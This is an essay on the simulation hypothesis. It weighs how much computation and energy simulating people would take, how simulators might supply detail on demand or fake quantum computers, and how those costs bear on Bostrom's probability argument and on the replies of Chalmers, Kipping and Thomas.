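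Vazza (2026) replied to Edge and Brown on the social network Mastodon in April and stood by his paper. He wrote that he had tested the versions of the simulation hypothesis that physics can test, and had said openly that physics could not test a simulation of one mind or simulators in an entirely different universe. He does say this in the body of the paper. In the abstract, however, he claims to rule out "any version of the simulation hypothesis" on grounds of energy or power, and his calculations don't support that. They rule out a complete Earth computed continuously to the precision of neutrino physics, but they barely address how much energy or computing power it would take to simulate people.

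### What a brain does on twenty watts

A living brain goes through its full quantum evolution in real time on roughly 20 watts. So at least one arrangement of matter does with little energy what, according to the quantum objection, would take too much. An atom-by-atom simulation of the same brain that erased one bit per operation would need 2.9×10^23 watts, about 10^22 times as much. In a broader argument of this kind against Vazza, Cannon says that something evidently has the energy to run the world we experience, so our own existence is a "proof of concept".

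Whether this counts as simulation depends on what the word means. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, holds that all physical systems register and process information merely by existing, and he gives figures for the universe's computation "if one chooses" to regard it as computing. In that sense, a brain computes its own next state, as does a stone. In an ordinary simulation, one system represents another, and its operators can set the starting state, pause it, copy it, read out the results and use the same machine for something else. A brain that simply obeys the laws of physics has none of these features. If it counted as simulating itself, everyone would be simulated even if no simulator existed, and the simulation hypothesis would be trivially true. Cannon's version has the same weakness, because a world can exist without anybody running it.

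Neurons use much of the brain's 20 watts to pump ions back across their membranes. The brain doesn't need this power to follow the equations of quantum mechanics, since a dead brain in a freezer follows them just as exactly without any power supply of its own. A computer needs more resources because it has to represent those equations in parts that its operators can control and keep free of errors.

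The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which would make the brain's example relevant to computers. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies this principle to the brain but objects that someone would have to specify the starting quantum state of about 10^26 particles and their surroundings, and that even an exact simulation would produce only one possible course of events instead of a forecast. Neither objection matters much to simulators who only want humanlike people.

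The roboticist Alan Winfield conjectures the opposite in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence, the singularity and simulationism*. He proposes that any non-trivial simulation of a complex system uses more energy than the system itself. By his estimate, simulating the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* takes about 9 joules an hour, roughly 2,000 times what the whole living worm uses. He also reports that the program AlphaGo used about 50,000 times as much energy in a two-hour game as its opponent, Lee Sedol.

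Those figures describe present-day computers and do not follow from a law of nature. A weather forecast uses far less energy than the storm it predicts. At Landauer's limit and 300 K, a synapse-level brain simulation performing 10^17 operations per second would need only 0.3 milliwatts if each operation erased one bit, or about 0.04 watts if each erased 128. Winfield's conjecture is much more plausible for an exact simulation, in which the computer has to track everything the real system does.

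Simulators could also avoid computing brains by connecting real ones to a simulated world. At 20 watts each, the brains in one complete human history would use 3×10^21 joules, which the Sun emits in about 8 microseconds. This figure excludes the energy needed to grow the brains, keep them alive and compute their surroundings. The inhabitants would not be simulated people in Bostrom's sense, because their minds would run on real brains rather than on a computer. They would still have humanlike experiences, and might be unable to tell from them that their world was simulated.

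## The body, the laboratory and detail supplied on demand

Bostrom uses the estimate for the nervous system as the estimate for a whole person, which assumes that the rest of the body and its surroundings add almost no computation. This is plausible only if a simulation can leave out most of the world's fine structure until somebody looks for it. The human body is a good test of this because people feel their bodies all the time and doctors can remove tissue from them.

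### Coarse by default

In Bostrom's 2003 paper, the simulators omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store distant stars in highly compressed form. Objects in inhabited places may need continuous simulation, but only at the scale people ordinarily see. The simulators keep track of what everyone believes, so they know when someone is about to observe something microscopic and can fill it in then. Vazza's calculation, by contrast, assumed that every part of the Earth is computed all the time. If something goes wrong in Bostrom's version, the simulators can edit the brains of the people who noticed, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again differently.

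In his 2025 FAQ, Bostrom compares supplying detail on demand to computer games that draw only what the player can see and use rules to generate new landscape as the player arrives. He expects superintelligent AI to invent the details and fix inconsistencies. Because the observers' brains are part of the program, the simulators might even predict where the observers will look next.

Bostrom makes an exception for computers. An image from an electron microscope only has to look right, since its user usually can't check it against unobserved parts of the microscopic world. But a computer uses unobserved microscopic events to produce results that people can check, so the simulators may have to run every computer down to its logic gates. Bostrom considered the extra computation negligible, though he added in a footnote that machines might eventually take more computing power to simulate than nervous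 systems. They don't yet. The supercomputer LineShine performs about as many operations per second as 22 human brains, using his highest estimate for a brain. If simulating each of its operations gate by gate takes ten thousand operations, simulating LineShine takes as much computing power as simulating 220,000 brains, or about 0.003% of what the world's eight billion people would require.

### What the body sends to the brain

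The body affects experience mainly through nerves and blood. Bostrom's figure of 10^8 bits per second covers delivering signals from the senses, but the simulators also need a model of the body to work out what those signals should be, for example as the stomach empties or a twisted knee swells. Blood carries oxygen, sugar, hormones, drugs and the immune signals that cause fever. A neuron responds to the concentration of a hormone around it, not to the route each molecule took, so the simulators can track concentrations instead of the body's 7×10^27 atoms.

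The planet-sized computer could also simulate the body in considerable detail. A model that tracked 100 quantities in each of the body's about 30 trillion cells, and updated each quantity ten times a second using ten operations per update, would need 3×10^17 operations per second. That is three times Bostrom's highest estimate for the brain. With the body included, the computer could run about 500 billion human histories a year instead of two trillion.

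Simulating illness doesn't require modelling every cell, even though a cancer can start with a mutation in one. The simulators can choose the time and place of a tumour at random and start modelling it once it is large enough to matter. They do have to get the probabilities right, because epidemiologists would notice if heavy smokers got lung cancer no more often than other people. Ageing is easier to simulate, since it can consist largely of slow changes in stored quantities, such as the stiffness of the arteries.

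People who lose all feeling below the neck after a spinal injury remain conscious. This suggests that the body affects experience through what reaches the brain, rather than directly through the body's quantum states.

### A biopsy, a genome, a scan and a drug

When a pathologist looks at a sliver of kidney under an electron microscope, the image has to fit the patient's symptoms, the urine tests and any other slices of the same sample. It doesn't have to match where the molecules were a minute earlier, because nobody recorded that. The simulators could therefore invent the image, provided they know what diseased kidneys look like and keep the image afterwards. They have less freedom with brain tissue. If a surgeon removes a piece of cortex to treat epilepsy and a laboratory maps its synapses, the map should match the synapses the program was already simulating. The simulators can copy these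 and invent only the finer structure.

A genome is harder to invent, because it has to agree with those of parents, siblings and children, with inherited diseases, and with any later test of the same person. But it takes little storage, because a child's genome is copied from the parents' genomes, with several dozen points where the copying switches from one parental chromosome to its partner, and about 70 new mutations. A kilobyte can record these switches and mutations, so 100 billion people would need about 100 terabytes, plus the full genomes of a founding population.

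An MRI scanner detects the spins of hydrogen nuclei, which sounds like a case for quantum simulation. A cubic millimetre of water contains about 7×10^19 of these nuclei, far too many for an exact list of amplitudes. But the scanner measures only their combined magnetization M, which physicists calculate with the Bloch equations:

dM/dt = γ M × B − (M_x, M_y, 0)/T_2 − (0, 0, M_z − M_0)/T_1

Here B is the magnetic field, γ is a constant for hydrogen nuclei, and M_0 is the magnetization at rest. T_1 is the time the magnetization takes to recover along the field, and T_2 is the time it takes to fade perpendicular to it. Both differ from tissue to tissue. Each small volume needs only three changing numbers, so a scan of ten million volumes needs 30 million. The result has to agree with earlier scans and with what a surgeon later finds, so the simulators should calculate it from a stored anatomy.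 They could invent a harmless cyst that nobody had seen before, but they would then have to keep it in the stored anatomy.

When a drug is designed from quantum calculations, the chemist's prediction has to agree with the measured strength with which the drug binds to its target, and both have to agree with how patients recover. The simulators are running the chemist's computer, so they get the prediction as a by-product. Copying it into the measurement would be risky, because later chemists may do better calculations, and they would eventually notice if measurements always shared the errors of the software in use at the time.

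Computing the molecules properly would be safer and would take little computation. At 10^6 operations per atom per step, simulating an enzyme in water (40,000 atoms) for a microsecond takes 4×10^19 operations, as many as simulating one brain for 400 seconds at Bostrom's highest estimate.

### Answers that anyone can check

Simulators have more trouble with answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Factoring is the standard example. If people in the simulation build a large quantum computer and use it to factor a huge number into primes, anyone can check the answer by multiplying the primes together, so the simulators cannot substitute a plausible but wrong answer.

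The simulators may already know the factors, though. The best-known test number, RSA-2048, has 617 digits, and somebody made it by multiplying two secret primes on a computer. If we are simulated, the simulators were running that computer and can look up the primes. People could prevent this by choosing a number that nobody made by multiplying primes, such as the first 2,500 digits of pi, because no brain or computer in the simulation would contain its factors.

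The simulators could also factor the number themselves. The number field sieve, long the standard method for ordinary computers, needs roughly

e^(1.923·(ln N)^(1/3)·(ln ln N)^(2/3))

operations for a number N. On a quantum computer, the number of gates grows roughly with the cube of the number's length.

| Length of the number | Operations on an ordinary computer | Time on the planet-sized computer | Quantum gates, compared with 2,048 bits |
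|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 bits (617 digits) | 1.5×10^35 | under a microsecond | 1 |
| 4,096 bits | 10^47 | 1.5 days | 8 |
| 8,192 bits | 6×10^62 | 18 trillion years | 64 |

Simulators could therefore factor RSA-2048 even if they had only ordinary computers and had lost the primes. Our own computers are far behind. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that the record reached 896 bits in September 2026. But people with a quantum computer that could factor RSA-2048 would need only about four times as many qubits to pose a problem that the planet-sized computer could not solve by this method.

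### Quantum computers by late 2026

No such quantum computer exists yet. In *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, Hangleiter (2026) says that breaking present-day cryptography would take billions of gates and thousands of logical qubits, which error correction keeps nearly free of errors. He expects the next generation of machines to have about 100 logical qubits and run up to a million gates. In *Alice & Bob*, Ivezic (2026) reports a company's estimate that 22,593 "cat qubits", which are designed to resist one type of error, could factor RSA-2048 in three days.

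Quantum computers have already done things that ordinary computers apparently can't, which physicists call quantum advantage. The leading example is random circuit sampling, in which the machine runs a random series of gates and outputs strings of bits, some more often than others. To score the strings, experimenters need their correct probabilities, which no ordinary computer can calculate for the largest circuits. They therefore score smaller or simpler circuits and extrapolate.

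When Hangleiter informally polled researchers in the field, fewer than half thought that anyone had achieved quantum advantage. He thinks someone has, but he concedes that the experiments leave a loophole if nature, or the supplier of the machine, is cheating. Simulators could use that loophole to fake the results, but the fakes would have to survive later checks. Google's 2019 experiment with 53 qubits was too hard to score directly at the time, but researchers have since calculated its score and confirmed Google's estimate. Random bits would have passed in 2019, but the later calculation would have exposed them.

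In July 2026, Martiel, Chung and colleagues tried to close part of the gap with *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*. They ran a 64-qubit circuit with 12 extra qubits to detect errors, and kept only the runs in which they detected none. This let them certify a fidelity of at least 0.349, where 1 is perfect, without simulating the hard circuit. IBM announced the result in *Quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation*.

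By November 2026, ordinary computers had caught up with the new version too. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, produced the same number of samples on eight graphics processors in 864 seconds, against 870 for the quantum computer, with a fidelity of at least 0.908. They attribute the weakness partly to the error checks. The gates that make the circuit hard for ordinary computers could go only where the checks would not detect them, mostly near the end, where they add little work. Qiu and colleagues stress that this need not apply to all such experiments.

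The certificate would not expose a simulator in any case, because it is valid only if the device and its measurements are what they appear to be. A test that requires no trust has to use the output alone, and the known tests of this kind based on well-established cryptography need about as large a machine as factoring does. Some newer proposals hide a secret in the circuit that only the person checking it is supposed to know, but simulators who can read that person's mind and laptop would know it too.

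### What the simulators could do about a quantum computer

The simplest solution is for the simulators to run the inhabitants' program on a quantum computer of their own. A machine that factors large numbers needs thousands of logical qubits, compared with at least 10^27 for the exact state of a brain. A civilization that can turn planets into computers should be able to build one easily. Factoring large numbers is therefore a problem only for simulators who have nothing but ordinary computers.

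Those simulators could compute that one device in full if it had few enough qubits. A hundred logical qubits have about 10^30 amplitudes, and updating them all for a million gates takes about 10^36 operations, which the planet-sized computer could do in a microsecond. At 150 qubits, the list of amplitudes would no longer fit into the 10^47 bits that Sandberg estimated for a Jupiter-sized computer.

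Beyond that size, the simulators would have to interfere by adding noise to every large machine, cutting off its funding, or ending the simulation. A few failures would look like ordinary engineering trouble. But if the machines always failed at about the same size, even with good enough parts, physicists would notice the pattern and suspect that quantum mechanics breaks down there.

In a comment under his 2017 post, Aaronson suggests that one scientific reason to build large quantum computers is to test whether we live in a classical simulation that fakes quantum mechanics only when needed. He says it was the first reason Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, wanted to discuss with him. A working large quantum computer would be evidence only against a simulation run on classical computers of limited power.

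### Knowing when someone is looking

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder objects in Big Think that Bostrom never explains how detail on demand would work. She asks what algorithm could pick out the conscious parts of a world, recognize what they intend to do, and quickly fill in the details without observable inconsistencies. Neukart, Indset and colleagues (2022), in *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis*, relay her comparison with climate models, which divide the world into cells tens of kilometres wide. Weather is nonlinear, so events inside a cell affect the larger pattern. Climate scientists have to approximate the missing physics, and they get it about right only because they can check their approximations against observations.

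Picking out the conscious parts would be hard in a program that simulated only particles and had to identify which ones formed a brain, but Bostrom's simulators start with the brains, so each one is labelled from the beginning. Reading people's intentions is harder, but the simulators may not need to. They could pause the simulation just before light from the microscope reaches somebody's eye and compute the image then, and nobody inside would notice.

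Checking what people see against what they have seen before would also take relatively little computation. At 1,000 operations for every bit the senses deliver, this would take 10^11 operations per second for each person, a millionth of Bostrom's highest estimate for the brain. A complete log of everything people have ever sensed would have about 1.5×10^28 bits, which would easily fit in the planet-sized computer.

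The climate comparison is the stronger part of the objection, but forecasts and simulations have different purposes. A forecaster has to predict the storm that will really happen, whereas a simulated storm is the real one for the people inside and only has to be plausible to them. Those people include meteorologists, who will compare thousands of storms with their own equations, so the simulators need approximations at least as good as any their inhabitants will ever use. If physics at the base level resembles ours, the simulators can test these approximations against real weather, as climate scientists do.

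### Records that have to agree

Every detail the simulators invent becomes a fact that later details have to fit. Stored blood from 1959 turned out to contain HIV, although doctors did not recognize AIDS until 1981, and the genes of that old virus had to fit the family tree of the later strains. A simulation that had filled the test tube with generic blood would have needed to add the virus afterwards, with the right mutations. As the records grow, each new detail could contradict more of them, and finding one that fits them all could become hard.

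Game designers partly solve this problem with programs that can generate a landscape from a fixed starting number, so that a player who returns to a valley finds the same trees even though the program hasn't stored them. This makes repeated observations agree, but not different kinds of evidence. For that, the simulators should store common causes and derive the effects. If they keep a record of each year's weather, they can work out a tree's rings when somebody fells it, and the rings will match those of other trees nearby. Similarly, they could use a stored family tree of viruses to work out what to put into the test tube.

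Some errors would still get through, but a few contradictions would look normal because real laboratories also mislabel samples and publish results that nobody can repeat. A contradiction that kept recurring would stand out, because scientists average over many measurements to remove ordinary mistakes.

A commenter named Ted, writing under a 2024 post by Aaronson, points out that the simulators only have to detect when a simulated person has found a flaw, then rewind the simulation and fix it. This takes little computation if the person notices within seconds. If someone discovers a contradiction after thirty years, rerunning those years for eight billion people takes about 5 percent of the computation needed for a whole human history. Twenty such repairs would double the total, which hardly matters for a simulation at the level of synapses but could matter a great deal at the level of atoms.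 The people in the discarded years would also have been conscious, and they would still have lived those years even if the simulators deleted the records.

Editing minds would save the computation but could be a large job. The simulators would have to change the discoverer's memory, the notebooks, the emails, and the memories of everyone who had heard about the anomaly. Bostrom notes that our brains usually keep us from noticing that we are dreaming, however strange the dream. The comparison makes editing look easier than it is, because a dream involves only one mind, while other researchers can read about a published measurement and repeat it.

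### Edited minds and the evidence for the argument

If simulators edit memories and records, they may have edited the evidence about brains and computers on which the simulation argument relies. Bostrom answers a more general form of this worry in his FAQ by considering two cases. If we are not simulated, no simulator has tampered with our evidence, so the argument is unaffected. If we are simulated, simulations of people like us exist, so we don't need the evidence to show that they are possible. How much simulated people could learn about the physics outside their simulation is a separate question.

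Frequent editing would cause a worse problem, because people need their memories to reason at all. In 2003 Bostrom mentioned that simulators might skip parts of people's lives and give them false memories of the missing time. A woman might then remember a biopsy that the simulators never computed. Simulating a medical history this way would take very little computation, but someone who thought the practice was common could not trust her memory of having checked the argument's premises, or of having read them.

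A defender of Bostrom therefore needs simulations in which editing is rare. Bostrom seems to expect this himself, since he thinks reports of glitches come from hallucination, misremembering and fraud even if we are simulated. How rare editing could be depends on the simulators' computing power. Simulators who run brains at the level of synapses would have plenty left to compute a kidney or an enzyme properly, but those who use nearly all their power on the atoms of the brain would have to simulate everything else more crudely, and would have more mistakes to hide.

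## What the cost does to the probability that we are simulated

Bostrom's formula has no separate term for cost, because the cost is hidden in N_I, the number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilization runs. To bring it out, let B be the number of operations such a civilization spends on ancestor-simulations over its whole existence, and let C be the number that one simulated history takes. Then N_I = B/C, and

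f_sim = f_P·f_I·B / (f_P·f_I·B + C)

The simulated share is exactly one half when C = f_P·f_I·B. Above that break-even cost, most people are unsimulated.

### The break-even cost

The table gives the break-even cost of one history for four budgets. The budgets for the Sun and the galaxy again assume that each operation erases one bit at 300 K.

| Budget | Operations | Break-even cost if f_P and f_I are 1 in 100 | Break-even cost if both are 1 in a million |
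|---|---|---|---|
| Planet-sized computer, one year | 3×10^49 | 3×10^45 | 3×10^37 |
| Planet-sized computer, a million years | 3×10^55 | 3×10^51 | 3×10^43 |
| The Sun's output, ten billion years | 4×10^64 | 4×10^60 | 4×10^52 |
| The Milky Way's output, ten billion years | 10^75 | 10^71 | 10^63 |

A synapse-level history takes 1.5×10^37 operations at Bostrom's highest estimate, which is below every figure in the table. An atom-by-atom history with classical forces takes 1.5×10^64, so it requires both the galaxy's resources and the more optimistic values of f_P and f_I. Simulated people could be rare even if civilizations are able to run such histories. A civilization that used all the Sun's light for ten billion years could finish nearly three atom-by-atom histories, but if only one civilization in ten thousand did this, about 0.03 percent of people would be simulated.

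Large errors in the cost often make little difference to f_sim. With the smallest budget, and f_P and f_I at 1 in 100, f_sim is still 99.5 percent if a history costs a million times more than Bostrom's highest estimate. It falls to 68 percent at a hundred million times, 17 percent at a billion times, and 0.02 percent at a trillion times. Nearly all of the drop happens within a factor of a hundred on either side of the break-even cost. Gwern, in *Simulation Inferences*, allows for an error of five orders of magnitude in Bostrom's figure and finds that it hardly matters. That is correct for a simulation at the level of synapses, but the same error could determine whether we are probably simulated if every atom has to be simulated.

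The population assumption in Bostrom and Kulczycki's patch also starts to matter near the break-even cost, where N_I is only 10,000 if f_P and f_I are both 1 in 100. If civilizations that never run simulations typically had a hundred times as many people as simulating civilizations had before maturity, the break-even cost would be about a hundred times lower.

Such adjustments make little difference when the cost grows exponentially with the number of qubits. Suppose a history required updating the full list of amplitudes only once, at one operation per amplitude. With the galaxy's budget and the optimistic values of f_P and f_I, f_sim would fall to one half at 236 qubits and to 0.1 percent at 246. For a brain with one qubit per atom, f_sim would be a decimal point followed by more than 10^25 zeros, and multiplying the budget by a trillion would remove only about twelve of those zeros.

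### When the required detail is uncertain

Nobody knows how much computation it takes to simulate a person, so an estimate of the probability that we are simulated has to combine several possibilities. Suppose someone is 90 percent confident that synapse-level detail is enough for a conscious person, 9 percent that a simulation must follow every atom, and 1 percent that it must compute the exact quantum state. Suppose also that f_P and f_I are each 1 in 100, and that each interested civilization runs a planet-sized computer for a million years.

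| Detail required | Credence | Simulated people for each unsimulated one | f_sim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 90% | 2×10^14 | almost 1 |
| Every atom | 9% | 2×10^-13 | almost 0 |
| Exact quantum state | 1% | practically none | practically 0 |

The simplest way to combine the f_sim values is to multiply each by its credence and add the results, which gives 90 percent. With the galaxy's computing power, simulators could run large numbers of atom-by-atom histories, and the average rises to 99 percent. Under this method, the quantum objection can lower the probability by at most the credence one gives it. A person who was 60 percent sure that consciousness requires an exact quantum state, and that nobody could have enough computing power to calculate one, could be at most 40 percent confident of being simulated.

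The 90 percent figure depends on the assumption that a reasonable number of civilizations survive and want to run simulations. If we follow Bostrom's early suggestion and divide our confidence evenly among the three alternatives, the simulation hypothesis starts with a probability of about a third. Multiplying that by 0.9 gives about 30 percent.

These are probabilities for people who don't know the true value of f_sim, which may well be very close to 0 or 1. Chalmers makes a related point about Bostrom's wording in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*. Bostrom's premises support only high confidence that either something prevents simulations or we are simulated. They do not establish that, unless something prevents simulations, we should be confident that we are simulated.

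### Averaging fractions or counting people

Averaging does not change the 90, 9 and 1 percent, even though vastly more people would exist if simulating synapses were enough. This fits the self-sampling assumption, which is that you should reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers who actually exist. If the class contains only people with our kind of experience, your existence is no evidence of how many of them there are.

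The rival self-indication assumption holds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more people like you, in proportion to their number. Write R for the number of simulated people per unsimulated person, which is f_P·f_I·N_I. For credences c and a fixed number of unsimulated people, the two rules are

averaging: P = Σ c·R/(1+R)

counting people: P = Σ c·R / (Σ c·R + 1)

In the example, counting people gives a probability of about one in 190 trillion that we are *not* simulated. The objection then has almost no effect, even for someone convinced of it. Someone who saw only one chance in a million that simulating a brain at the level of synapses produces consciousness would still get odds of about 200 million to one in favour of being simulated. This looks more like a problem with the rule of counting people than a discovery about brains. Bostrom made a similar complaint about the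 self-indication assumption. In his example, a philosopher tells physicists not to bother testing two theories because one of them predicts many more observers.

There is a less extravagant way to get the same numbers, though. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, asks what we should believe about the ratio *on the supposition that we are unsimulated*, when our evidence about physics and computers can be taken at face value. The odds of being simulated are then at least the expected ratio. For example, suppose that if we are unsimulated, there is a 90 percent chance that no simulated people exist and a 10 percent chance that there are a hundred for each unsimulated one:

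- "Unsimulated, and no simulated people exist" is nine times as likely as "unsimulated, in a world with simulated people".
- "Simulated, in a world with simulated people" is a hundred times as likely as "unsimulated, in a world with simulated people".
- So being simulated is at least 100/(9+1), or ten times, as likely as being unsimulated.

Thomas's method gives a probability of at least 91 percent that we are simulated. If the same 90 and 10 percent are instead our credences before we suppose anything about our own place in the world, averaging gives 9.9 percent. The results differ because the 10 percent in Thomas's method already takes into account that we are unsimulated, while under averaging it does not. We would be very unlikely to be unsimulated in a world with a hundred simulated people for every unsimulated one. Under averaging, learning that we are unsimulated would therefore cut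 the credence in such a world from 10 percent to about 0.1 percent.

The force of the quantum objection therefore depends on where the 90 percent for synapses comes from. If it is the ordinary judgement of a neuroscientist who presumes that her instruments show real brains, it is natural to treat it as Thomas does, and the objection loses almost all its force. Anyone who prefers averaging has to accept that proof that we are not simulated would be strong evidence that brains take a great deal of computation to simulate, or that the assumed values of f_P and f_I are far too high. That is odd, but less odd than being nearly certain because of a one-in-a-million chance. Thomas's conclusion also assumes that we have no other evidence that bears much on whether we are simulated, which Thomas admits some theories of evidence deny.

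### Kipping's even odds and Chalmers's 25 percent

The best-known published calculations use averaging. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, merges Bostrom's first two alternatives into a "physical hypothesis", on which nobody simulates conscious beings, whether from inability or choice. He gives this hypothesis and its opposite a probability of one half each. If the opposite is true, there is one base-level reality and N simulated ones, so the probability that we live at the base level is

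P(base) = 1/2 + 1/(2(N+1))

With one simulation, the probability that we are not simulated is 75 percent. With nine it is 55 percent, and it approaches 50 percent from above as the number of simulations grows, so we are always less likely to be simulated than not. Kipping counts realities instead of people, but says this changes little if the people are spread evenly among the realities. He also treats our existence as equally likely on both hypotheses, so neither hypothesis becomes more probable by predicting more people.

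Excessive cost is one way for the physical hypothesis to be true, but this calculation has no separate term for it. The result comes almost entirely from the even split at the start. Bostrom calls that split "rather shaky" in Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* and points out that the same reasoning would give his three alternatives a third each. Adding excessive cost as a fourth alternative would reduce each to a quarter, even though we would have learned nothing about brains or computers. Kipping himself thinks the simulation hypothesis should start with a lower probability because it is so elaborate.

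In *David Chalmers on Reality+*, a Future of Life Institute interview about his 2022 book, Chalmers puts the chance that conscious humanlike simulations are possible at 50 percent or more. He gives a similar figure for the chance that civilizations will make many of them if they are possible. Treating the two as roughly independent, he gets a probability of at least 25 percent that we are simulated, but he stresses how speculative the numbers are.

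Chalmers includes sims taking too much computer power in his list of sim blockers but gives no separate figure for it. It probably belongs with the second 50 percent, since a simulation can be possible in principle and still take too much computer power to run in large numbers. A critic who thinks he overlooked a 10 percent chance of this could lower his total from 25 to 22.5 percent, but that would count it twice if his 50 percent already allows for it. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers tells a sceptic that even 10 percent for each of the two steps would leave 1 percent. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel puts his own credence between 0.1 and 1 percent.

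### Cheap simulations and the people in them

Bostrom argued against Vazza that simplified simulations would vastly outnumber complete ones, and the same argument applies to levels of detail within the brain. If simulators divided their computing power equally between synapse-level and atom-by-atom histories, they would run 10^27 synapse-level histories for each atom-by-atom one. If they devoted all but a millionth of their computing power to atom-by-atom histories, the synapse-level ones would still outnumber them by a factor of 10^21.

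This is a good reply to Vazza, but it assumes, without showing, that the first premise of the quantum objection is false. If a conscious person requires an exact quantum state, the low-compute simulations contain no people, and multiplying their number by 10^27 adds nothing to f_sim, which is a share of people rather than of programs. The support for the reply comes from separate evidence that brains work despite noise and that thought doesn't depend on exact microscopic states. That evidence is the reason for giving synapses 90 percent, and the number of low-compute simulations doesn't strengthen it.

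Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, also expect the simulations that need the least computing to be the most common, but they consider the possibility that these contain no conscious people. If consciousness takes a lot of computing and has little practical use, simulators may fill their worlds with figures who only behave like people. They reply that consciousness may be a side effect of computation in general, which is possible but again assumes something about minds. Summers and Arvan (2021), in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, go further and argue that if consciousness or its qualities are basic features of matter, as panpsychists and some related philosophers believe, the only way to live in a simulation may be as a brain in a vat.

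Turchin and colleagues also discuss an unusual way of counting minds, which weights each one by the energy its computation uses. Their reason is that an engineer could slice a computer lengthwise into two thinner ones running the same program, and this doesn't seem enough to double the number of people. On this view, a simulated mind that used a millionth of a brain's energy would count for a millionth as much as a real one, though a billion such minds would still outweigh it. They don't mention that simulations needing less energy would then lose their advantage altogether, because a joule would add the same weight of experience whether simulators used it to run one mind or many. The energy needed per mind would matter only if it were so high that nobody could run such a mind at all. Few people will want to accept this way of counting, since it implies that an inefficient computer makes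 its inhabitants count for more.

The relevant quantity is the computation required per conscious person, which is not always lowest in the world with the most people. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Chalmers compares one simulation of a billion conscious people with a million simulations that each contain one conscious person surrounded by mindless figures. The large simulation contains a thousand times as many conscious people as all the small ones combined.

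Even the small worlds may take a lot of computing. Suppose a convincing imitation of a person takes a hundredth as much computing as a conscious brain, roughly the ratio of Carlsmith's preferred figure to Bostrom's highest one. A world with one conscious person and 999,999,999 imitations would then take about as much computing as ten million conscious brains. Simulators might save most of this by running the imitations only when the conscious person meets or hears of them, though Chalmers doubts that this would save much in the modern world. A resident of New York may remember a trip to San Francisco in detail and talk to people in California by video, and the simulators would have to work out what those people would have said.

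### Simulators with different physics

All the estimates so far of the computing needed and available are based on physics as we observe it. The physicist Max Tegmark objects that they are irrelevant because the computing power that matters is that of the simulator's universe, "about which you know essentially nothing". Chalmers replies in the *Online Appendices* that the inference from our universe to the simulator's works in one direction. If our universe can support simulations of people, any universe that contains ours can too, because whatever runs inside ours also runs inside it.

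Even if our universe could not support such simulations, we might still be simulated, because a larger universe with other laws might support them. Chalmers says in the interview that the physics of a simulated world tells its inhabitants fairly little about the physics of the world outside. Even if our physics is perfectly continuous, so that no finite digital computer could reproduce it exactly, the simulators might have analogue computers. Kipping correctly concludes that physical arguments can't convincingly rule out the simulation hypothesis.

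Appealing to simulators with unknown physics weakens Bostrom's argument, however, because his enormous N_I is based on known ways of building computers. We can't produce such a number for these simulators, since we don't know how fast their computers are, how many of them exist, or why they would simulate creatures like us, who would not be their ancestors. Bostrom allows that we may live in a simulation made by beings quite unlike us, but says that it is unclear how to estimate the probability, and that he concentrated on ancestor-simulations because the method is more solid there. Gwern assumes that the simulators' physics resembles ours because that is the simpler hypothesis, and accepts that radically different physics could invalidate any conclusions.

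If the quantum objection were correct about our physics, the simulation hypothesis would still be possible, but counting simulated and unsimulated people would no longer support it. Someone might still give it a probability of 5 percent, but she could not use Bostrom's formula to judge whether that was too high or too low.

### An argument against its own evidence

Differences in physics also raise a problem for the argument itself. Bostrom's premises about computing power rest on observations of our world. If that world is a simulation, the observations may apply only to the simulation. Fabien Besnard made this objection in a 2004 manuscript. In 2013 the philosopher Jonathan Birch developed it as a charge of selective scepticism, because the argument requires us to doubt our evidence that we are ordinary physical human beings while trusting evidence from the same world about how much computing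 power is available.

Bostrom intends his reply to the worry about edited evidence to cover this objection too. He holds that if we are simulated, his third alternative is true, and if we are not, the original reasoning applies, so at least one of the three alternatives is true either way.

Birch rejects a reply of this kind in an online discussion of his paper, *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*. He says that once we suppose our evidence is accurate, it becomes much less likely that we are simulated, so we may no longer treat ourselves as random members of the whole population. This seems correct, but Bostrom's claim that nearly all people are simulated could still be true even if we were among the exceptions. The two-case reply therefore defends Bostrom's list of alternatives, but getting from that list to a probability that *we* are simulated takes a further argument.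 Thomas offers one that uses our evidence only on the supposition that we are unsimulated and derives the odds from there.

Neither reply helps against the quantum objection. Even if we are unsimulated and our evidence about physics is sound, the objector can use that evidence too. If it shows that simulating a brain takes too much computation, all three of Bostrom's alternatives may be false. Thomas's rule then sets only a lower bound of roughly zero on the odds that we are simulated, which any odds would satisfy.

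In Chalmers's version of the two cases, we are probably in a simulation whether or not our evidence about computing power is badly misleading. If it is misleading, the most likely reason is that we are in a simulation, and otherwise the original argument applies. The second case fails if accurate evidence shows that simulating people takes too much computing power, a possibility that Chalmers leaves open.

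If the objector's premises are true, she can show that the evidence Bostrom relies on gives us no reason to think we are simulated. But she can't argue that we are unsimulated because simulating a brain takes too much computation for *any* simulator. If we are simulated, her figures may describe only the simulation.

### Simulations inside simulations

Simulated people might build computers and run simulations of their own, but every operation of a simulated computer is also work for the computer at the base level. If imitating one operation takes ten thousand real ones, as in the estimate for running simulated machines gate by gate, a synapse-level history takes 1.5×10^37 operations when the base-level simulators run it directly, 1.5×10^41 when people inside that history run it, and 1.5×10^45 one level further down. Nesting therefore increases the number of operations needed per person and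 can't raise the total number simulated above B/C, where C is the number of operations a direct simulation takes. The simulators could avoid the extra work if they recognized a nested simulation and ran it directly, but that would only bring the number of operations back to C.

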